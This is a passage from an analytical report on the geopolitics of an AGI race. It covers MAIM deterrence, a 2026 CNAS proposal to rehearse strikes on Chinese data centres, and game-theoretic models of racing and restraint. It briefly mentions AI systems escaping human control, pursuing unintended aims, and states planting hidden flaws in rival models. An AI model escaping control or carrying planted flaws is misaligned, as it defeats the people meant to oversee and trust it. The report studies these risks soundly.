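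Others object to the recommendation itself. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published the same month as the proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this description better fits the bid for dominance, and that a state threatening to stop the bid is defending itself. They add that many of the dangers their critics raise, such as attacks based on poor intelligence, come from any race to superintelligence. They are right that the preventive motive existed before anyone named MAIM. But a government that follows their advice to leave its data centres exposed makes an attack more likely to succeed, and must trust its rivals to attack only when it has crossed a line.

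### How far the nuclear comparison goes

MAD and MAIM both depend on mutual vulnerability, which makes defence look threatening. A nuclear power with a perfect missile shield could attack without fear of retaliation. This was one reason the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences by treaty in 1972. Under MAIM, a state that moved its AI work into a mountain would similarly alarm its rivals.

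Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and doubt that MAIM has any of them in the same form. The table summarizes their objections and the answers to them.

| Nuclear deterrence | Objection to MAIM (Wildeford and Delaney) | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A launch is an unmistakable trigger | AI improves gradually, with no equivalent moment | An intelligence recursion can serve as the trigger, and threats can deter without a precise one |
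| Each side can see an attack coming | States may hide projects or misjudge what their rivals' systems can do | States can agree on inspections |
| Each side knows who attacked it | AI could disguise the source of an attack | Fear of sabotage deters even if nobody could trace it |
| Weapons for retaliation survive a first strike | Nobody knows whether this would hold for AI | MAIM does not depend on retaliation |
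| Retaliation is almost certain to succeed | Sabotage may fail, and owners can rebuild | Today's large data centres are easy to damage |
| The weapons stay under human control | Advanced AI may not | This danger is part of the case for MAIM |
| Both sides understand the situation | Governments do not yet think in these terms | They will as the stakes become clear |

The answers about attribution and retaliation are sound. Wildeford and Delaney at times treat MAIM as a contest in which each side's AI attacks the other, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors use the term for states sabotaging AI projects by any method. Sabotaging one country's project would also not stop that country from sabotaging others.

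But the answer about retaliation also shows the largest difference between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to punish an attack after it has happened, when there is no doubt about what the enemy did. The enemy must take the first violent step, so a state that wants to keep the peace only has to wait, and hesitation in a crisis usually helps. Under MAIM, a state that wants to preserve the balance must strike first, at a project that has not yet harmed anyone, because of what it expects the project to become. If it hesitates, its rival can carry on working and MAIM fails.

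Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and compare MAIM instead to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison is closer but less encouraging. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with when it was bombed in 2025. It then stopped cooperating with inspectors, and the fighting resumed the following year. Hendrycks and Khoja also ask less of MAIM than MAD has delivered, hoping that it will hold for some years, until states can set up an arrangement they can verify.

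### Where to draw the line

To deter a rival, a state needs a line that both sides recognise, a way to detect a crossing in time, an attack that works, and a threat that the rival believes. It must also assure the rival that staying behind the line will keep it safe. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence development, uses a similar checklist from the deterrence literature. He considers the proposal's main fault to be the lack of a clear line that others can monitor.

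Hendrycks's example of a red line is a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis objects that this is the last point at which a state could respond. The same systems might write ordinary software one month and design their successors the next, so very little would separate acceptable use from a decisive lead.

A state could also approach the line through "salami slicing", a series of steps each too small to justify an attack. AI already speeds up the work of AI researchers, and its share of that work can grow gradually, with no clear point at which people stop being needed. A company that kept a few researchers to approve its systems' plans could deny that its research was fully automated.

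Drawing the line earlier, at the abilities that would make automated research possible, creates other problems. Developers improve their models broadly, so a model built to be better at programming will probably be better at AI research too. They often cannot predict how good a new model will be at a given task, and they can make it considerably more capable after its main training. A foreign government would have to judge all of this from outside.

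Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can deter without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat. Delaney adds the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Nobody has said exactly what would get one shot down, but the possibility still deters Russia, which would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO would never respond.

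These examples show that vague threats can work, but in both the event is easy to recognise. Everyone would notice if the American power grid went down, and a radar operator can see a jet cross a border. With AI, the two sides might disagree about whether anything had happened.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Inspectors can count chips and buildings, and an attack at that stage would do more to prevent dangerous AI. But a government would then be threatening projects that might be harmless, such as those that would lead to better medicines, and Abecassis accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits. His version would stop the development of advanced AI altogether, while Hendrycks and his co-authors want to deter only its most dangerous forms. Hendrycks and Khoja are willing to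 consider earlier lines if drawing one at recursion turns out to be too late, and expect inspections would help states commit to them.

### Detecting a bid in time

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of possible ways to govern AI, treats the threat of sabotage as a situation that the world may reach by default and that would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and was able to sabotage it. Jason Ross Arnold focuses on the first condition in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. He warns that states that can see little of each other's progress may be surprised by a sudden advance.

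For sabotage to arrive in time, the following must hold:

time to confirm the threat + time to decide and attack < time from first warning to decisive lead

Suppose, using invented numbers, that country A begins an intelligence recursion that will give it a decisive lead in eight weeks. Country B sees the first signs at once, perhaps because A has moved many of its researchers to other work, but B needs twelve weeks to be sure what the signs mean and two more to decide and attack. B's attack would come in week 14, six weeks too late to prevent A's lead.

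If A knows this, the threat gives it little reason to hold back. B cannot deter A by promising to punish it afterwards, because by then A could disable B's forces or ignore B's demands. A's only reason for caution is that B might act before it has proof.

B therefore has a strong incentive to attack at the first signs of a bid for dominance. If only three in ten such warnings are correct, seven in ten of its attacks will hit a project with some other purpose. A then has reason to hide its work whatever its intentions, which makes the signs harder to read. Debs and Monteiro described the same pattern in Iraq, where fear of a hidden programme led to an attack even though no such programme existed.

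The lower steps of the ladder could partly solve B's problem. If a covert cyberattack in week 2 set A back by seven weeks, A's decisive lead would come in week 15, and B would have time to confirm its suspicion and carry out the main attack in week 14. Seven in ten of the cyberattacks would still hit the wrong target, but they would do much less damage than missiles. This is the best argument for the ladder, although B would need to have already prepared a cyberattack that reliably delays A long enough. B could also draw its line more than six weeks earlier, or persuade A to admit inspectors to confirm the facts faster.

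How realistic this example is depends on how fast a recursion would be. Abecassis finds it plausible that a recursion could outpace rivals' ability to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. If it took a year, B would have about nine months to spare in this example. Nobody has observed a full recursion, so a government would have to rely on forecasts of both its own timetable and its rival's.

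Better information would help, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular because B cannot credibly threaten to attack if A crosses a line that B cannot monitor, and B can monitor the line only after the threat has worked. B could instead threaten something else that A values, but A would probably see that as blackmail, and B could not be sure that A was not hiding something from the inspectors.

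### Whether sabotage would work

Hendrycks and Khoja point to the weaknesses of present AI projects. Data centres cost billions of dollars and are hard to build underground because they give off so much heat. Most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. They argue that fixing these weaknesses would take so long that a country which tried would fall behind.

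Abecassis doubts that these weaknesses would let a state stop a project for good. Developers watch their models closely during training and can return to an earlier saved copy if something goes wrong. Damage to hardware spreads unevenly because companies run different machines in different places, and the owner can limit it by switching off the power. He cites an estimate that even Stuxnet reached only 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have affected.

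Abecassis has also seen sabotage tried in two tabletop exercises, in which participants act as governments in an imagined crisis. The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both kept making progress, but more slowly. He has not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development, though he admits the sample is limited.

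Sabotage might be more effective if it damaged a rival's trust in its own models. Delaney points out that China could plant hidden flaws in American models, or merely claim that it had. The United States might then hesitate to use those models in its armed forces, which is where any decisive advantage would have to come from. Such doubts would weaken a rival without destroying anything, but they might also lead a worried government to give control of its weapons to a system it had not tested enough, because it had no better one.

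*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects become highly resistant to cyberattacks and other covert interference, a state that wants to stop one can threaten only missile strikes. It would lose the milder options that could slow a suspicious project while it checked the facts. Governments also improve security for good reasons, such as keeping models away from criminals, so a rival's ordinary precautions cannot easily be told apart from preparations for a bid for dominance.

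### Whether the rival would believe the threat

A threat from China to destroy American data centres would be believable only if China was willing to accept the consequences. Wildeford and Delaney cite the American nuclear posture review of 2018, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could make their choice harder by threatening massive retaliation against any sabotage. It might then use nuclear deterrence to protect an AI project meant to help it escape nuclear deterrence.

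The threat is also weaker because governments regard training an AI model as a normal commercial activity and bombing another country's data centre as an outrage. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them, so American leaders might assume that it was bluffing again.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials learn what superintelligence could do, and point out that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. A state could also show its resolve by escalating gradually. But governments already tolerate a good deal of espionage and hacking, so doing both gives little evidence of whether a state would fire missiles at a nuclear power.

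Countries with weak AI industries may be more dangerous than China in this respect. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to use sabotage because it cannot compete in any other way. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that such a country might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' work. Because Russia has no leading AI project to lose, American threats against Russian AI would do little to restrain it, and MAIM would not be mutual.

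### What a state gains by stopping

Even a credible threat may fail if complying is as bad for the rival as being punished. Rehman and colleagues point out that a state which gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. The state may as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails.

Another invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that a state values sole possession of superintelligence at 100 and would have to spend 10 on the attempt. Let r be the chance that its rival detects the project and stops it for good. Trying is then worth

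100(1 − r) − 10

The table shows how high r must be before the state prefers to hold back.

| What the rival offers or threatens | r must exceed |
|---|---|
| Sabotage of the project, and nothing for holding back | 90 per cent |
| Sabotage plus wider attacks that cost the state a further 90 | about 47 per cent |
| Sabotage, but a secure settlement worth 50 for holding back | 40 per cent |

If sabotage usually only delays a project, as Abecassis expects, r will be far below 90 per cent. He concludes that MAIM would have to rely on wider attacks, which are much more likely to lead to general war. In the example, a good settlement achieves slightly more than that threat, provided the state trusts its rival to honour the settlement.

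Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. The threat would steer it towards less risky methods and make it spend money on protection instead of research. If it hardened its data centres and refused to talk, other states would know its intentions were hostile. That inference is unsafe, because a government that only feared attack might also harden its data centres, as Burdette and Demelash advise. Or it might refuse inspection only to protect its secrets.

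The benefit of holding back also depends on what the other side does. Delaney expects the United States to escalate if China sabotages American projects while building up its own. He thinks that if China were frightened enough to use sabotage, it might also agree to limit its own AI in return for American limits. Each government would then have to restrain its own companies, and Abecassis warns that a government may instead let them continue for fear that intervening would spoil its chance of winning. Wildeford and Delaney add that some Americans would see such a deal as giving in to blackmail, or would not want to give up the chance to make the world more democratic.

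Hendrycks and Khoja believe threats must come first, because states will not submit to inspection without a strong reason and will not trust an agreement that nobody can enforce. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favors mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. Delaney recommends research on verification whichever view is right, since it would shorten the time a government needs to confirm a threat and would let a state prove that it had stopped.

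## The 2026 proposal to rehearse stopping a Chinese AGI project

Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted the great powers to deter each other by threatening sabotage. In August 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, recommended that the United States first find out what such an attack would involve. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, he proposed an exercise to test when and how the government might stop China from developing AGI. Within days, news sites in several countries reported that he wanted to bomb Chinese data centres.

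### Why AGI might not bring dominance

Stokes does not forecast whether anyone will build AGI. He supposes that it is imminent or already exists, and describes five ways it could change the balance of power between the United States and China:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over the world's information
- new military capabilities
- AI systems that pursue the wrong aims on a large scale or escape human control
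- political effects further downstream.

These dangers would probably arrive at different speeds. Economic growth accumulates over years, so a trailing state would have time to watch and bargain, but a new weapon or an uncontrollable system might leave it only weeks. A government considering an attack would need to know which danger it feared.

Stokes doubts that AGI would automatically make its owner dominant. The owner would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do at lower cost than the alternatives, which he thinks could sometimes prove unworkable. Fearon makes a similar point about new weapons. Such delays and failures would make the shift in power smaller or slower, leaving more room for a bargain.

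It is also unclear whether China is racing for AGI. Stokes considers four interpretations of Chinese policy and finds some truth in each. AGI is becoming a higher priority for the government, but it does not guide China's AI developers as it does those in Silicon Valley, and it might never do so. Di, a Chinese scholar, makes the sceptics' case in *China's AI Strategy*, contrasting an American quest for machines that surpass people with a Chinese preference for specialised systems that bring practical returns.

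The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research organisation, takes the opposite view, that the Chinese party-state now considers AGI attainable and necessary. Part of its evidence is a statement by the head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba that AGI is certain to come. Company heads have commercial reasons to say this, so the statement is weak evidence of what the party intends. The state's funding of computing centres and research is better evidence, but China would want those for ordinary AI too. An American attack on a large Chinese data centre might therefore destroy one built for another purpose.

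### What a trailing state could do

Stokes divides the competition into four phases. In the first, both countries are pursuing AGI; in the second, one is close to it; in the third, only one has it; and in the fourth, both do. He warns that the phases might blur if AGI arrives gradually or unnoticed. Officials might then prepare to prevent a Chinese system that already exists, or to respond to one that does not.

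A state that had fallen behind could steal or reverse engineer the leader's technology, or sabotage the leader's systems with agents or cyberattacks. Stokes thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation (quoted in Wilkins 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). One reason, according to Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама*, a Bulgarian news report, is that states already tolerate them to some extent as conduct short of war.

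The last option is to destroy data centres with missiles and bombs. Stokes considers this the most dangerous option and the most likely to escalate. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* acknowledges this despite its title. He writes that such an attack would cross a line the United States and China have never crossed. His options include strikes before China has AGI, which would be preventive in this report's sense, and strikes on the data centres that run a finished system.

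Unlike the other options, theft would leave China's AGI intact, but it would shorten the time during which only China had it. The United States would then lose less by waiting and have less reason to attack. But if the American government feared that nobody could control the system, it would gain nothing by making a second copy.

China has the same options. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that the United States leads in advanced models by some months, so China is currently more likely to fall behind. Stokes worries that a surprise breakthrough could reverse this. TechRadar's reviewer asks whether China would then be justified in bombing American data centres to protect itself. If the danger of a rival's AGI were enough on its own to justify an American strike, it would justify a Chinese strike equally well.

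### What Stokes recommended

The exercise is one of nine recommendations. Stokes also wants the government to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems, open diplomatic channels on AI with China and with allies, and keep American technology from helping Chinese developers. Other recommendations concern investment, the spread of authoritarian digital infrastructure, democratic alternatives for other countries, and help for societies that AGI disrupts. He also advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first, a more definite position than the one he takes on force.

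Stokes has also urged President Trump to discuss military AI with Xi Jinping, in an article written with Daniel Remler and included in CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a collection of the think tank's work on China. Stokes and Remler think the two countries could agree on measures to prevent accidents without putting unrealistic limits on military technology.

Several reports presented bombing China's data centres as a proposal, when it was an option. Wilkins introduced the proposal as a plan to "simply bomb" them, and TechRadar's headline did much the same. So did the AI-written summary in the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. Wilkins and TechRadar also wrote that Stokes treats AGI as inevitable, though he assumes its arrival only for the sake of the analysis.

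According to *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 中华网, Stokes told an online audience on 3 September that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify an attack. They would also have to work out which sites to attack, with which weapons, and how likely a general war would be. This work would go beyond discussion and prepare for a possible attack, although it could also persuade officials that an attack would be a mistake.

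The American planning against China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964 had some of that effect, since it clarified some of the difficulties without committing either president to using force. But officials did that planning in secret. If the American government held an exercise of the kind Stokes proposes and China learned of it, Chinese officials could not know whether the Americans were studying an attack or practising one.

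### The reaction in China and the United States

Commentators at the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the report highly inflammatory and said talk of attacking civilian infrastructure was indistinguishable from terrorism. They noted that Kurt Campbell, a co-founder of CNAS, later coordinated White House policy on the Indo-Pacific, and warned that the report's ideas could reach government in the same way. They described the proposed strike as "preemptive", though it would be preventive.

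The article on 中华网, which came from the news site Guancha, also condemned the report as reckless. Its writer conceded that a think tank's report is not a decision by the American government, but argued that openly discussing such strikes is enough to damage relations. The two articles show that the distinction between rehearsing a strike and advocating one had little effect on how Chinese media presented the report, but they don't reveal what Chinese leaders privately believe.

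William Hartung of the Project on Government Oversight, an American watchdog organisation, raised two objections, according to 中华网. He said that an attack could start a war between two nuclear powers, and that attacking data centres over how China might or might not use them in future would be extremely reckless. The second objection would hold even if China could not retaliate, because it concerns the evidence of how China would use the data centres. An exercise could help with that problem only by showing officials how much they would not know.

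Some people who take AGI very seriously also reject talk of bombing. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk given before the CNAS report appeared, Mark Beall called this rhetoric irresponsible but said it was spreading in the world's capitals. He expects governments to be more tempted to attack as they realise that AGI could bring a decisive and perhaps permanent advantage. Burdette and Demelash similarly find that such beliefs make an attack more likely.

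### Data centres under attack in 2026

States had already begun to attack data centres when Stokes published his report. In March 2026, during the renewed war with the United States and Israel, Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The Intercept (2026) describes drone strikes and notes that Iran had named sites belonging to Microsoft, Google and others as "Enemy Technology Infrastructure".

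The military effect of Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres is uncertain. TechRadar's reviewer wrote that Iranian missiles had knocked American warfighting systems offline. But The Intercept reported on 20 March that it was not publicly known whether the sites did military work, or whether the attacks had hindered American, Israeli or allied forces. The strikes are therefore poor evidence that bombing a data centre disables an enemy's AI.

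An article from Georgia Tech reports that a missile, apparently American or Israeli, also hit a data centre of Iran's state-run Bank Sepah in Tehran on 11 March. Iranian state media claimed an attack on an Oracle data centre in Dubai on 2 April.

These attacks make it harder to argue that governments would regard data centres as off limits. They are much weaker evidence about a strike on China, because a war was already under way and Iran hit American companies' buildings in smaller countries that have no nuclear weapons. Most American and Chinese data centres are in their home countries, and the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the United States Military Academy, expects this to protect them from all but the most aggressive attacks. There is also no sign that Iran was trying to stop anyone from building AGI.

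*Clouds of war*, from the United Nations disarmament institute (UNIDIR), points out that many data centres are the size of small cities and would be very expensive to defend against bombs. Their owners designed them as businesses, but do prepare for cyberattacks and natural disasters so that services can continue elsewhere when a site fails. This would help after a bombing too. But the same buildings often serve both soldiers and civilians, so an attack might also interrupt services that ordinary people depend on.

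### Why destroying one site may not be enough

Like the reactor at Osirak, a data centre is expensive and slow to replace, but the most valuable thing in it, a trained model, may also be stored elsewhere. A model consists of numbers called parameters, and a trillion of them, at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, which fit on a portable drive. The owner can move a model before an attack, as Iran could move its enriched uranium, and can also copy it.

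The copies that developers save during training also shorten the delay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has ten equal data centres. Training a model takes three of them six months, or 18 centre-months of work. After four months a rival attacks, when 12 centre-months of the work are done. The government spends a month clearing other work from up to three of the surviving centres, then resumes training there. The attack delays the model by the following amounts:

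| Centres destroyed | A recent copy survives | No copy survives |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10, including all those training the model | 1 month | 5 months |
| 8 of 10, including all those training the model | 2 months | 8 months |

In this example, a surviving copy matters more than five additional data centres. An attacker would therefore want to destroy every copy, but satellites cannot help find them and bombs might not destroy them all.

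The example makes recovery look easier than it would be. Training works best when very large numbers of chips are close together with fast connections, and the surviving centres might have different machines or too little power. AI research also takes many experiments, so losing eight centres out of ten would slow each new model until the country rebuilt. The country would also need data centres to run the finished model, because a few copies of an AGI would do less for an economy or an army than millions would.

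An attacker could exploit these difficulties by destroying most of a country's computing power. That would be easier if the work came to depend on a few dozen enormous data center campuses, a concentration that worries the Modern War Institute. But bombing dozens of sites across China would be open war against a nuclear power. A strike small enough that the conflict might stay limited would probably delay the work by only months.

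Finding the right sites would be difficult too. Beall notes that nuclear weapons require enrichment plants and leave radiological traces, while AGI needs computing power, electricity and expertise, which exist in dozens of places.

### What exercises can show

RAND has already put people in a position like the one Stokes wants officials to rehearse. Predd and colleagues describe six runs of an exercise called Two Moonshots, in which participants advise the American president. Someone playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion, and participants consider options their staffs present.

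The exercise has two turns. In the first, intelligence reports indicate that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company announces that it has reached what it considers AGI and asks for direct government support. Participants can't easily check either the reported Chinese plan or the company's claim, so they have to judge how credible each one is.

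Participants argued about what was holding AI companies back, and often favoured more investment and looser energy rules. Some suggested giving companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Those who expected a first-mover advantage were more willing to risk destabilising relations with China, and the measures they proposed would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. Those who worried more about AI's danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Both groups had the same intelligence reports, so their different beliefs about AGI probably explain much of the disagreement.

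This fits Mueller's argument that stability depends on what leaders expect from AGI, but it does not measure how likely war is. The participants advised one government and faced no Chinese team that could retaliate, and with only two turns they had little chance to discover the consequences of their advice. Their existing views may also have shaped both what they expected of AGI and how they wanted to treat China. For example, a person who already distrusts China may find it easier to believe that a Chinese advantage would last.

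A small number of runs also limits what an exercise can show. Even if the chance of an attack were 39 per cent in each run, six independent runs would all end without one about one time in twenty. Six peaceful runs therefore cannot show that an attack is rare, though they can show how people reason and where they disagree.

The exercise Stokes recommends would be more informative if officials played it several times with different facts. The Chinese project might be real in one version and an ordinary data centre that analysts had misread in another. A separate team should play China and decide whether to retaliate, because American officials who wrote the Chinese response themselves could make a limited strike look safe by assuming China would accept it. The officials could also switch sides and consider whether they would accept a Chinese strike on Virginia or Texas as limited.

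## When both sides gain by holding back: the race as a game

Exercises like the one Stokes proposed show how particular officials reason about AGI. Game theorists work more abstractly, writing down what each side would gain or lose from every combination of choices, then looking for combinations in which neither side would want to change its choice alone. In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) applied this method to two countries such as the United States and China. They found that the outcome depends mainly on whether the countries fear a hurried AGI more than they value being first.

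### The RAND model

Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one, which takes resources away from reducing risk. They choose once, at the same time. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. That country receives A, and the other receives B, the value of adopting the technology after its rival has built it.

If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c when AGI arrives. This cost covers the danger of an uncontrolled AI, of new weapons made with its help, and of conflict between great powers. A country can therefore expect:

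- (A + B)/2 if both keep to the baseline pace
- (1 − x)A + xB − c if it alone accelerates
- xA + (1 − x)B − c if only its rival accelerates
- (A + B)/2 − c if both accelerate.

Suppose a country expects its rival to keep to the baseline pace. By accelerating, it gains an extra chance of being first and brings the cost c on itself and its rival. It accelerates if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If a side expects its rival to accelerate, it will suffer the loss c whatever it does. Accelerating then improves its odds without adding to that loss, so it always accelerates.

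The table gives one country's payoffs for three values of c, with the invented numbers A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25. The left side of the condition is then 0.25 × 80 = 20.

| Own pace | Rival's pace | c = −10 | c = 10 | c = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 70 | 50 | 30 |

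When c is −10, accelerating is beneficial in itself. Both countries accelerate, and both prefer the result (70) to mutual restraint (60). Abraham and colleagues consider a negative c implausible, though people who think that AGI is safe and that delay leads to deaths believe something like it.

When c is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, yet both end up with 50 when they could have had 60 by both holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects questioned separately. Each does better by betraying the other, but both would do better if both stayed silent.

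When c is 30, mutual restraint becomes stable, because a country that accelerated alone would get 50 instead of 60. But mutual racing is stable too, because a country that slowed down alone would get 10 instead of 30. Both countries prefer mutual restraint, but they have to coordinate to reach it.

Even a very high c does not make restraint certain in this model, because the model makes the debatable assumption that both countries suffer the full loss even if the careful one builds AGI first. If they suffered it only when a country that had accelerated built AGI first, racing would be a trap for values of c up to about 27. If c were above 80, a country would hold back even against a racing rival, to keep its one-in-four chance of building a safer AGI first.

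### What changes when the choice repeats

Governments can revise their plans as AI develops, but two governments in a prisoner's dilemma would still race if they knew exactly how many rounds of competition remained. Neither would hold back in the last round, so neither would have a reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first. Abraham and colleagues instead assume that AGI fails to arrive in any given round with probability p, so nobody knows which round will be the last.

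While they wait, the countries earn interim returns from ordinary progress in AI. Each receives C if both hold back and D if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it receives F and the other receives E. In the simplest version, each country chooses one pace and keeps to it until AGI arrives. Mutual restraint is then stable if

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

Abraham and colleagues conclude that a distant AGI makes cooperation easier because interim returns then matter more. This is true only if restraint also brings higher interim returns than accelerating does (C is larger than F). If C is 3, F is 5 and c is 30, for example, restraint is stable only if the countries expect AGI within about six rounds on average. If AGI is further off, the extra returns from accelerating outweigh the danger it brings.

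Restraint is easier to sustain if each country can watch the other and respond. In one arrangement, which game theorists call a grim trigger, both hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. Their condition for restraint to last can be rearranged as

c + p(C − D)/(1 − p) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D)

The left side is what a country loses by breaking the arrangement, which includes the eventual harm from a hurried AGI and lower payoffs in the meantime. The right side is what it gains from one round of acceleration before its rival responds. The table applies this to the trap above, with c = 10, C = 3, D = 2, E = 1 and F = 5.

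| Chance per round that AGI does not arrive, p | Average rounds until AGI | Value of holding back | Value of accelerating first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 60.75 | 67.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 63 | 63.5 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 72 | 64.4 |

With AGI five rounds away, holding back becomes stable, even though it wasn't in the one-off game. The governments also have to be patient. If they valued each round less than about 70 per cent as much as the one before, a government would do better by accelerating first, even in the bottom row.

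A round lasts as long as a country needs to notice that its rival has accelerated and respond. If AGI is five years away and a round lasts one year, the countries are roughly in the bottom row. If a round lasts four years, they are in the top row, where restraint fails. Faster detection can therefore help as much as AGI arriving later.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found a similar effect in a model of two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm's AI gets ahead of that research. The firms race when the danger is low, and the leader pauses to let safety research catch up when the danger is high. In between, either pattern is stable. Pausing is easier to sustain when firms are patient and safety research is faster. It is harder when firms can hide new capabilities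 for longer, because each can build a larger lead before the other responds. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China, but their firms compete for a flow of profits, with no final prize for reaching AGI first. A government that expected a decisive strategic advantage from getting there first would be harder to hold back than these firms.

The RAND model also keeps p constant, though AGI may become more likely each year as research accumulates. Restraint that was stable when AGI was five rounds away could then fail as AGI came closer. A government that foresaw this would have a reason to break the arrangement early, before its rival did.

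### Root's models and cumulative risk

Abraham and colleagues let countries choose only how fast to go. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, also considers sabotage. It starts with a one-off prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth but each country does better by sabotaging the other. It then adds "wonder weapons" that follow from AGI breakthroughs, repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes. Each addition makes competition more intense and less stable.

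Repetition therefore makes matters worse in Root's models, but it can sustain cooperation in the model of Abraham and colleagues. These results are compatible because repeated play lets governments cooperate if they are patient and can respond in time, but it does not ensure that they will, and it also gives them more chances to do harm.

Root's last model adds dangers that accumulate, including misuse of AI, its spread to more actors and misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. He finds that these dangers could create conditions for the two countries to cooperate on limiting the spread of AGI. A risk can seem tolerable in any one year but grow large over time. A hypothetical 3 per cent annual chance of catastrophe, for example, becomes about 26 per cent over ten years. A government that would race after weighing the benefits of winning against one year's risk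 might hold back if it considered the whole decade.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

The RAND example is a prisoner's dilemma when c is 10 and a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, when c is 30. In a trust dilemma, each side would hold back if it were sure that the other would too, so it is enough to convince each of them that the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, someone has to change what the sides gain or lose before both will hold back.

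Katja Grace argued in TIME in 2023 that AI was not a classic arms race, because the winner might be the AI itself. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where anyone who sprints may drown everyone. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay from August 2026, turned the argument into a simple model. Its author, who teaches philosophy, was responding to the commentator Hunter Ash, who had claimed that restraint could not work unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%".

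In that model, nothing changes if neither side builds superintelligence. If one side builds it, there is a probability d that it loses control, which costs everyone L. Otherwise the builder gains W and the other side loses as much. If both build, each has an even chance of being first. A side that is sure its rival will hold back does best to hold back too when

(1 − d)W < dL, or d > W/(W + L)

If losing control is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 per cent, as Ash supposed. If it is 9 times as bad, the threshold is 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 per cent. The essay notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of doom at 10 per cent or more, and concludes that cooperation with China should be possible by AI company heads' own standards. But company heads do not speak for governments, and leaders may value victory very highly. One reader objected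 that a leader might hope superintelligence would save him from ageing and death.

The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race. A government that dreads Chinese domination can still be in a trust dilemma, because that fear gives it no reason to race against a China that has stopped. But the fear does raise how confident a government must be that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. Suppose d is 20 per cent and losing control is 9 times as bad as winning is good. If losing the race is only as bad as winning is good, a government should hold back once it is about 44 per cent sure that its rival will. If losing the race is as bad as losing control, it needs to be 80 per cent sure.

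Katzke and Futerman argue that cooperation is achievable and that the race is a trust dilemma, because even the winner risks war, loss of control of the AI and domestic tyranny. Whoever controlled superintelligence could overpower their own country's courts, legislature and voters as well as foreign armies, so a victory for the United States might end American democracy. This risk makes winning less valuable to most citizens, though perhaps not to the few who would hold the power and might also decide whether to race.

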